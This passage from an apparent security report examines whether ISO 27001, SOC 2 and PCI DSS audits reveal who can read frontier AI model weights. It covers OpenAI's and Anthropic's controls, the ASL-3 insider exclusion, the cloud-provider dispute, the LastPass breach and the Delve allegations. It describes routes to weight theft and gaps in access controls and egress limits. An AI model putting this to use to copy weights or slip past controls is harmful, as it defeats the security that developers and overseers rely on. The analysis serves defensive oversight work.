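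A strict assessor could still reduce the number of administrators. She could ask under 7.2.2 why someone who manages backups needs to read the weights, since the Council's guidance advises against giving a backup administrator the same privileges as the overall administrator. She could also doubt that a single store has thirty "responsible" administrators under 7.2.6. With five administrators, standing access would fall to 5 × 168 = 840 account-hours a week. That is a sixth of the original figure but still 42 times the 20 account-hours from ten two-hour elevations a week. Any of the five could also copy the weights without anyone else's help.

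The lab would do better to apply the conditions for shared accounts in 8.2.2 to every account that a person can use to read the weights. It would have to replace "exceptional circumstance" with "stated task", because engineers need the weights for ordinary work too. Nobody could then use such an account without a documented reason and a manager's explicit approval, and access would end with the task. The lab would also need to set a maximum duration, since the Council's wording doesn't give one, and to bar managers from approving their own requests.

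### OpenAI's PCI DSS compliance

OpenAI is one AI developer that reports PCI DSS compliance. According to its *Trust Portal*, the compliance covers "the components of ChatGPT that support delegated payment processing", which handle payment information for purchases from supported merchants. The announcement gives no assessor or assessment date and refers customers to the portal for the documents. The public therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's compliance is based on a full report or a questionnaire, although this information is public for ATPCO.

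OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page gives the same narrow scope, in a list that also includes SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A reader who skims the list could easily assume that all three cover the same systems. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products each framework covers, was updated on 28 July 2026. It includes SOC 2, two ISO standards and American government programmes, but not PCI DSS. A customer should not expect documents about payment components to show who can read OpenAI's model weights.

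OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* also tells users not to enter card numbers, security codes or PINs into ChatGPT. This protects users and probably also helps to limit the scope of the assessment. If the company accepted card numbers in conversations, the servers that load the weights and run its models would be processing cardholder data. They would then be part of the cardholder data environment, and their administrators would be subject to the six-monthly review.

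## What OpenAI and Anthropic say protects their model weights

OpenAI arranges its compliance table by product, and Anthropic also ties its certificates to products. A weight store isn't a product, so a customer who wants to know about it has to read the companies' documents on how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Certificates

In a help-centre article on its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, Anthropic lists ISO 27001:2022, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (a standard for managing AI systems), both types of SOC 2 report, and a configuration suitable for American health data. A separate article covers consumer products. Anthropic presents the list as part of its commitment to "the safety and security of our users' information", which concerns customers' data rather than model weights.

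The ISO certificate may still cover more than the products in the article. Its scope statement would show whether it includes research systems. Anthropic provides compliance documents on request through its Trust Portal, and a customer should ask for the scope statement and the SOC 2 system description and check whether either mentions model weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes the company's security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and with ISO 27017 for cloud services, 27018 for personal data in public clouds and 27701 for privacy. Alignment does not require an outside audit, but the framework also cites "ISO 27001 certification" and SOC 2 Type II audits, so outsiders check part of the programme.

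OpenAI lists model weights, training data and customer data among the assets its security programme protects. This is more than Anthropic's help article offers, but it describes the programme's purpose, not the certificate's scope. OpenAI could run one security programme for the whole company and certify only the part behind ChatGPT and its API.

Other developers also publish safety policies separately from their certificates. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It lists measures against unauthorised access to weights among the common elements. Each policy is the company's own statement, and an ISO or SOC 2 auditor has no reason to test it unless the company brings it into scope.

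### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI wrote the framework to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has two pages on security, including a table of measures that OpenAI calls non-exhaustive.

The first row covers "unreleased model weights", which most naturally means weights that OpenAI hasn't published for download. That would include the weights of models that customers already use through ChatGPT. OpenAI encrypts these weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously and controls access to them. Its examples of access controls are multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging.

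The second row covers interface access, in which staff use the weights through a program without opening the files. OpenAI limits this to authorised staff, caps the rate of use and monitors it. The access controls are "subject to regular review". OpenAI says it "may" monitor and log the granting of this access, a weaker commitment than the detailed logging in the first row.

OpenAI mentions multi-party approval only for the weights themselves and regular review only for interface access. Its list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI may well use both controls for both kinds of access. But it doesn't say how often the reviews happen, whether anyone's access expires, or how many people have standing access.

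The phrase "multi-party approval" could also mean either that two or more people approve an engineer's role once, when she joins the storage team, or that they approve her access each time she needs the weights. The lab with thirty permanent administrators could therefore adopt OpenAI's wording without removing any of their roles, provided that two people had approved each one. A lab with no standing access could use the same wording, so a reader could not tell the two labs apart.

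OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some details, such as which software enforces the approvals or who gives them, because they would help an attacker. Knowing that access expires after a few hours seems less useful to an attacker, and Anthropic has disclosed that its own access does.

To guard against insiders, OpenAI lists background screening, regular training, and monitoring for unusual activity. It also runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) that restrict outgoing traffic by default. It does not state which insiders it expects these measures to stop.

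OpenAI promises to reassess the framework at least once every twelve months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Outsiders should therefore find out if it deletes multi-party approval from the table, but it could switch from approving each use to approving each role without changing the text.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic is more specific. It groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third, ASL-3, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed those safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

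The measure most relevant to standing access requires any employee who needs access to the weights to authenticate with a physical security key and give a justification. A second person must authorise the request when the employee makes it, and the permission then expires automatically.

This deals with most of the weaknesses of the thirty permanent roles, because neither a stolen session nor last month's approval is enough to access the weights. Anthropic's wording, "any employee", also appears to rule out a permanent administrator.

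It does leave out several details that matter:

- how long the access lasts.
- whether the second person must come from another team.
- whether an approval covers one copy of the weights or anything the engineer does in the window.
- who can change the approval rules, and whether that also takes two people.

Anthropic also lists remaining work, including "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems could get around some of the controls in May 2025. Anthropic does not disclose how many, or whether two-party control had exceptions.

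In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* had already recommended a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical systems and staff ask a coworker for time-limited access. It described this design as widespread at major technology companies and within reach of small labs. In October 2024, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), the company published a non-binding plan to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The 2025 report presents two-party control as an enhancement made for ASL-3 but also refers to its "continued use", so some version was probably in place earlier.

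#### Where the certificates fit

Anthropic's baseline standard, ASL-2, describes a security system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers, and it calls for "external validation like SOC 2 compliance". ASL-3 adds two-party control, among other measures. A customer who knew only that Anthropic had a SOC 2 report could not have told which of the two levels it had reached.

ASL-3 also requires plans for audits, including a sampling-based audit of whether the controls work in practice. This is much like the testing in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, except that the controls tested would include those for weights. Anthropic reports that outside auditors reviewed its initial design and suggested important improvements, but it does not name them or give their findings. It lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among the certifications that required audits, but does not state whether the certification auditors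 tested two-party control.

#### Slowing down the copy

Anthropic also uses egress bandwidth controls, which it calls more experimental. They restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, the limit makes them slower to steal.

Under a limit of 100 Mbit/s, copying out a terabyte would take 22 hours instead of 13 minutes, or five and a half hours if the thief first shrank the weights to a quarter of their size. An alarm that somebody answers within half an hour would then be useful, and even a careful daily log review might catch the full-size copy in progress.

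Anthropic doesn't publish its limit on outbound data. In 2025 it called the controls preliminary and said it expected "over time" to make the limits low enough that a theft would be very hard to finish undetected. The limits also have to allow ordinary work, because servers that answer users send out data all day and engineers have to move new models to data centres. Somebody must therefore be able to raise the limit, and that person's access matters as much as the storage engineers'.

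### Basic and sophisticated insiders

The ASL-3 security standard in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. A footnote then divided the insiders in two:

- A **basic insider** does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
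- A **sophisticated insider** has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic committed itself to robust controls against the first group and placed the second outside the standard.

Whether an insider counts as "sophisticated" under the definition depends only on access, not skill, so a recruiter who is a gifted hacker is a basic insider. All thirty engineers in the example lab would be sophisticated insiders, even if none of them had ever attacked anything. They would remain so after the lab abolished their permanent roles, because they could still request access.

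The ASL-3 standard therefore did not commit Anthropic to any particular level of protection against the people subject to two-party control. Anthropic still applies the control to them, and it probably stops some thefts. But if one of them persuaded a colleague to approve a request and then stole the weights, the theft alone would not show that Anthropic had failed to meet ASL-3.

The exclusion dates from 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated the standard. Until then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. The main danger at ASL-3 was that many people with basic scientific training would use an unguarded model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this was less likely to happen through theft than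 through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. It also argued that the relatively small number of employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk.

This argument is reasonable about how often theft might happen but weaker on what one theft could do. An employee who posted the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards at once, and Anthropic could not fix this the way it can patch a jailbreak. The exclusion is safe only if such a leak is very unlikely, and two-party control is one of the main reasons to think it is.

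A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a second difficulty. Criminal hackers were in scope, and they commonly take over an employee's account. A company that isn't protected against its sophisticated insiders may not be protected against a criminal who impersonates one. The physical key helps a good deal, since the criminal needs the employee to touch it. But malware on her laptop could still wait until she had been granted access for a real task and then use her session.

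In its announcement of ASL-3, Anthropic promised further work on more sophisticated insider threats.

### The dispute over cloud providers

The definition of an insider became the centre of a public argument in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. (RSP is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the ASL-3 standard.) His argument ran as follows:

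1. The policy committed Anthropic to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for those of the companies that host its models.
2. Anthropic sends Claude's weights to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres so that customers there can use the model.
3. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered it, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
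4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine. Anthropic had itself published a paper on the protections that would make this much harder, and most data centres had not adopted them.
5. Anthropic was therefore probably in breach of its own policy.

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile in the next year at about 6 per cent. He objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised in its policy, but he did not call its choice especially reckless.

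Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where the company deployed its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. The 2025 report likewise says partners must have equivalent controls, such as role-based access, audit logs and insider-threat protections.

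Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a different answer. He thought the May update put the scenario out of scope, since people with authorised access at a partner company are insiders too. Habryka replied that he had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some security background, and they had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the wider definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100.

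Karnofsky then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights. The footnote refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, a much larger group, and he wrote that he had asked around and still wasn't sure why. On his narrower reading, a data-centre technician who can touch the server but has no permission to open the weights is back in scope. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he noted that this was not his call and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners.

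The remaining technical question was whether physical access to a machine is enough to reach the data on it. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, whose design gives Amazon's staff no way to reach customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka answered that such hardware has a long history of failing against people with physical access to it, and neither side persuaded the other.

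No certificate would have settled the matter. Anthropic's SOC 2 report may carve out its cloud providers, as most companies' reports do, and the providers' own reports cover their controls in general, not an executive's order to bypass them. The exchange is more useful as evidence that the definitions were unclear. Two informed readers, one of them at the company, disagreed about whether a sentence excluded dozens of people or thousands, and an auditor would have had to resolve that before testing the standard.

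### The Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, no longer includes the ASL-3 security standard or its footnote on insiders. Anthropic now uses ASL levels only to describe the protections it has in place, and calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic doesn't name two-party control, and says the specifics may change as long as the measures stay at least as robust. Replacing the second approver with automated monitoring, for example, could be consistent with the policy if Anthropic judged the result equally strong.

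Other requirements in the policy can also reveal such a change. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its security measures and how well they work. It must then keep to its description of each measure or report noteworthy deviations. It may redact sensitive details but must disclose that it has done so. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without checking who can open the weights.

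The policy also covers insiders in its recommendations for the whole industry. These apply at a much higher threshold, when AI systems can fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thinks a developer should then be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much additional catastrophic harm. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone, arguing that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe. At that threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

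At the lowest threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry take only precautions against opportunistic theft. Its examples of these precautions do not include two-party authorization. Anthropic's own practice in 2025, as the company describes it, is therefore stricter than what it recommends to its competitors at that threshold.

### Rules written for weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which Anthropic lists among the guidance it draws on, deals with insiders more directly. Its third security level (SL3) is meant to withstand insiders, while Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 did not, in 2025, cover any insider who could access the weights.

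| Source | Second approver | Does access expire? | Insiders with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 (2024) | Several people, including a senior executive, for each full copy | Nobody has persistent access | In the threat model |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (2025) | One other person, for each request | Yes, after an undisclosed time | Outside the standard, though two-party control applies to them |
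| OpenAI, framework (2026) | Multi-party approval, at an unspecified stage | Not stated | Screening, training and monitoring, with no stated level of protection |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 (2026) | Not named | Not named | Addressed in industry recommendations at a higher threshold |

RAND's benchmarks are recommendations that no regulator enforces. The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 4 of the code's safety and security chapter covers security, and OpenAI's table follows its headings, such as the one on "hardening" interface access. The appendix appears to call for a review at least every six months of who may access unreleased weights, which would match PCI DSS and go further than ISO 27001 or SOC 2. OpenAI publicly describes only "regular review", so a customer who wants to rely on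 the six-month interval would need to check the code's wording and ask OpenAI whether it follows that interval.

As under PCI DSS, the example lab could follow a six-month rule and keep all thirty permanent roles.

### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft by people inside or outside the company.

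OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers the protection of weights and the response to safety incidents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic supported the law partly because it lets developers choose their own safety measures and prevents them from quietly abandoning their published practices.

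If a developer wrote "nobody has standing access to the weights" in a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, employees who knew this was false would have some protection if they reported it. But the law does not require developers to say this, and OpenAI's two pages on security do not mention standing access.

Illinois's SB 315 would add annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors check a developer against its own published framework, they face the same limit as a SOC 2 auditor. They could confirm that OpenAI regularly reviews interface access and that more than one person approves access to the weights, and still have no reason to report how many people can open the weights at any time.

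## The LastPass breach of 2022 and the Delve allegations of 2026

LastPass sells a password manager, which keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault that opens with one master password. On 27 July 2022, LastPass announced that it had gained ISO 27001 certification (LastPass, 2022). Sixteen days later, an intruder took over the home computer of one of the four employees who held a key to its backups. The certificate appears to have been genuine, so the breach shows the limits of an ordinary audit.

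In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies get SOC 2 reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions itself. If that is true, hundreds of companies have been showing customers reports that were not based on independent testing.

### Four people with a key

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud storage. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the decision of the UK's data-protection regulator, a thief needed three things to copy and read them:

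- a storage key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form among its source code
- a decryption key, which unlocked the storage key
- an access key for the Amazon storage.

Four senior employees kept the decryption key in their work vaults, since LastPass used its own product. My TechDecisions reports that, according to LastPass, the key was also kept in one other place, an automated system that coordinated the backups.

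The first intrusion gave the intruder the encrypted storage key. The intruder took over a software developer's company laptop, got into the development systems after the developer had logged in with multi-factor authentication, and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories. LastPass received an alert on 11 August but never found out how the laptop had been compromised.

On 12 August an intruder, possibly the same one, broke into a senior engineer's home computer through a known flaw in media-streaming software he used privately. Malware recorded his master password as he typed it. LastPass also required a second factor, but the intruder bypassed this with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted. The engineer had linked his personal LastPass account to his work account, a common practice at the company, so the same password opened both. His work vault held the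 decryption key and the access key.

LastPass had responded to the first intrusion by replacing its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. The intruder exported the contents of the engineer's vault on 20 August, and so presumably got the new keys. Replacing a key does little good if the intruder can still get into the place where the new one is stored. LastPass thought the storage key was still safe because only four people could decrypt it.

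According to the ICO, the thief copied the backups between 19 August and 22 September. LastPass gave a shorter period of two weeks, 8 to 22 September, in a statement quoted by the privacy commissioner of Alberta, Canada (Alberta OIPC (2023)).

The thief took the email and IP addresses of 1,631,410 customers in the UK, and the names, telephone numbers or postal addresses of smaller groups. The thief also took vault data belonging to about 1.2 million of the 1,631,410. The vault passwords were encrypted, but the addresses of the websites they opened were not. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the encrypted data, but a thief with a copy can go on guessing master passwords for years. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* cites a cryptocurrency investigator, ZachXBT, who found that hackers stole $12.38 million from LastPass users on two days in December 2024. This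 one investigator's finding doesn't establish how the hackers got in.

The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half of the £2,696,745 it had first proposed.

### The certificates in force

In July 2022, LastPass announced a certificate for the 2013 edition of ISO 27001. The press release does not name the certification body or state the scope. The ICO writes that LastPass was certified to the 2022 edition during the period it examined, from the end of 2021 to the end of 2024. ISO did not publish that edition until October 2022, after the copying had ended, so the 2013 certificate was presumably in force during the copying.

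It is harder to tell what LastPass's SOC 2 reports covered. When LastPass belonged to the software company LogMeIn, it told customers that they could download a SOC 3 report but would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the SOC 2 report. The ICO listed a SOC 2 Type 2 report among the company's current credentials in 2025. Neither source gives the dates of any report. Companies usually renew these reports every year, so one probably covered August and September 2022, but this is unconfirmed.

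The scope of an audit matters here because the thief never touched the service that customers log in to. LastPass (2022) told customers that the cloud storage was physically separate from its production systems. A SOC 2 description of "the LastPass service" could have covered the production systems thoroughly and mentioned the backups in one sentence. A description of an AI lab's systems could give spare copies of its weights just as little coverage.

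The ICO found that LastPass's failings lasted until 31 December 2024, so the company breached UK data-protection law for a long time while it held an ISO certificate. Certification didn't help its defence much. The ICO argued that customers of a leading password manager had a right to expect it to adhere strictly to the accreditations it advertised.

### What an audit would have asked

The lab with thirty administrators could pass an ISO 27001 audit. Only four people at LastPass had the key, and they kept it in tightly restricted folders. An access review would have found that all four still worked there and still ran the backups. A SOC 2 auditor testing whether the company restricted the key to authorised staff would have compared a list of the four authorised people with a list of the four who had access.

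The ICO points to a different ISO control, 8.1, which covers laptops, phones and other devices that staff use. An auditor checking it in 2022 would have found much to approve of. Staff could reach the internal network only from a company laptop, through an encrypted connection and after multi-factor login, and they had to enrol their phones before receiving company email. But they could open their work vaults in a web browser from any computer. To discover the problem, an auditor would have had to ask where the backup keys were, and then which machines the four engineers used to open that folder. A good auditor might have asked, but the text of ISO 27001 did not require it.

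The CIS Controls come closer, because a home computer running a media server fails Safeguard 12.8, which requires administrative work to be done on separate machines without internet access. The safeguard applies only if the assessor agrees that opening a vault full of keys is administrative work. The ICO thought it was, and applied the Cyber Assessment Framework of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats administration from devices the company doesn't manage as a sign of failure.

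The most useful idea in PCI DSS for protecting LastPass's backups would have been to split a key between people. LastPass had separated its keys by location, but one engineer's vault held two of the three items, and he could presumably access the source code that contained the third. If each of the four engineers had held only part of the decryption key, with any two parts needed to rebuild it, his computer alone would not have been enough. The automated backup system would still have needed the whole key, so LastPass would have had to guard that system as carefully as the engineers' computers.

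None of these checks concerns how long the four engineers held their access. Together they had 672 account-hours a week (4 × 168), compared with 5,040 for the thirty storage engineers, and their number was well below the 20 people RAND would allow to copy a model. The intruder needed only one of them, and used information from the first theft to choose a target. Giving permanent access to a few people is better than giving it to many, but it also leaves an attacker with fewer people to consider as targets.

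The ICO fined LastPass for letting senior staff open work vaults from personal devices and link their personal and work accounts, not for permanent access. It conceded that banning personal devices would not have ruled out the attack, since the developer in the first intrusion was using a company laptop.

Two-party authorization would have helped more, provided the keys also stopped working after each use, because someone who has copied a permanent key doesn't have to ask a colleague again. (Under the definition Anthropic adopted in 2025, this engineer would have counted as a sophisticated insider, although he was the thief's victim.)

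Amazon's software raised an alert on 15 October, 23 days after the copying had ended. The alert went to a mailing list with only one LastPass employee. The others worked for GoTo, the business from which LastPass was separating. The recipients were unsure who should deal with the alert, and the LastPass security team did not hear of it until 2 November. In August, by contrast, the company had opened a formal investigation the day after an alert and hired an outside firm the day after that. An auditor who sampled the August alert would have seen an exemplary response.

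### The accusation against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other frameworks, and promises to do so in days with the help of AI. Such software can collect evidence and suggest controls, but auditors have to run their own tests and form their own opinion.

In late December 2025 an email told a few hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet open to the public had exposed their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. The fullest version of the accusation is by deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, whose anonymous author claims to work for one of those clients and to have investigated with people at others. The main allegations are these:

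- The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. One oddly worded sentence about security software, from the section in which each company describes its own system, appears in 493 of them.
- Drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable opinion before the client had filled in its description, diagrams and signature.
- All 259 Type 2 reports record that the auditor could not test the same controls, because no client had suffered a security incident, changed key staff or lost a customer. The sentence about incidents lacks the same word in every report.
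- Rows of the spreadsheet that someone had filled with random letters produced reports containing those letters. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number under the opinion.
- Delve supplied ready-made evidence for clients to accept, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

The author also claims to have approached a director of one of the audit firms, who offered SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together for less than $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for at most about 13 hours of an auditor's time on both.

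Delve's chief executive denied the December accusations in an email to clients, which the article reproduces. He called the claims "falsified", told clients their reports were still valid and blamed human error for the exposed document. Delve also published an account of its process, which according to the article claimed that no two reports were the same. These denials came before the March article, so they don't answer its textual comparison. According to the article, Delve also defended itself to one client by telephone, saying that a draft is only a starting point and that every company in the business works this way.

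| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Delve left a document with client information and links to draft reports open to the public | Delve acknowledged this in the email that deepdelver reproduces |
| The reports share almost all their wording | deepdelver's count, which anyone with the leaked files can repeat |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, and audit firms signed them without testing | Alleged by deepdelver. Delve denied that its reports were fraudulent |
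| Clients' reports are worthless | Alleged by deepdelver. Delve told clients that their reports were valid |

### How strong the evidence is

Much of the repeated wording could be innocent. Companies that use the same software often adopt the same controls, an auditor may test the same control the same way each time, and the profession has standard wording for the opinion. Even the shared system descriptions might only mean that clients were too lazy to write their own.

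The repeated results are harder to explain, because they describe events at different companies. Suppose each client independently had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers during its three-month audit period, which is generous for a young software company. The chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. It is much more likely that somebody copied the sentence.

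The copying would be sloppy but not fraudulent if the results in the drafts were placeholders that an auditor replaced after testing. According to the article, however, the final reports match the drafts except for the audit firm's digital signature, and it gives comparisons for two clients. That is a serious point, but two is a small number out of 494. The author also has reasons to blame Delve, since by their own account their company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to customers.

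The audit firms' working papers, in which auditors must record what they tested and found, would settle the matter. They would show whether an auditor had tested all 259 companies or only signed the reports, because each company's tests would have their own samples, dates and names. The author didn't have those papers. State boards of accountancy, which license audit firms, can demand them, and firms in the AICPA's peer-review programme have to show some of their work to another firm. For ISO 27001, the body that accredited a certification company can inspect its files and withdraw the accreditation. A finding by any of these reviewers or by a court should count for more than the article or the denial, and a customer with a Delve-assisted report should look for one before relying on the report.

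The article names several AI companies as Delve clients. This report omits their names because an anonymous accusation is weak evidence, and a company on the list may have had good security and believed its audit was real.

### What a customer could notice

If the allegations are true, the wording of a lab's controls makes no difference. A lab could write "No employee has standing permission to read the model weights" into its SOC 2 controls while thirty engineers kept that permission, and the report would still record no exceptions. The earlier advice to choose a control that an auditor can test helps only if the auditor tests it.

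A careful reader has some chance of noticing that a report is fabricated. She can check that the firm on the cover holds the licence number under the opinion, and ask whether it is plausible that nobody important joined or left all year. She can also look for exceptions, which are checks that failed. The failed staff-handbook check in ANS Group's report is reassuring in one way, because somebody evidently asked for 25 signatures.

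Asking for the underlying documents works better still. According to deepdelver, quite a few large customers accepted the report without reading it, while others asked for the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, an attack that a company commissions against itself. Deepdelver's company had never had such a test and lost several deals. A customer worried about model weights can ask for a dated export listing everyone with permission to read them. That is hard to produce from a template, though a lab could forge it.

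### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

Two cases can't show how often audits fail, and there is little evidence on whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches than others. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading, because companies choose whether to get certified.

Suppose careful companies have a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year and careless ones 8 per cent, and that a certificate changes neither figure. If 80 per cent of certified companies are careful, their breach rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 per cent. If only 40 per cent of uncertified companies are careful, their rate is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6 per cent. The certified companies' rate would be 43 per cent lower only because more of them were careful to begin with.

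The bias can also make certified companies look worse. Companies often seek ISO 27001 or SOC 2 because large customers demand it, and a company with large customers has more worth stealing. Certified companies may also detect more of their breaches. LastPass learned of the theft of its backups from an alert by Amazon's monitoring, and a company without such monitoring might not have recorded a breach.

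A better study would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with others that got certified later. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the yearly breach rate from 4 to 3 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it would need about 5,300 companies in each group. Researchers would also have trouble finding out which group a company belongs in, since companies don't have to publish their SOC 2 reports. A breach may also occur in a system outside the certificate's scope.

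Even a large study of this kind would mostly count thefts of personal data, because the law commonly requires companies to report those breaches. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models' weights, which is far too few to compare developers with and without certificates.
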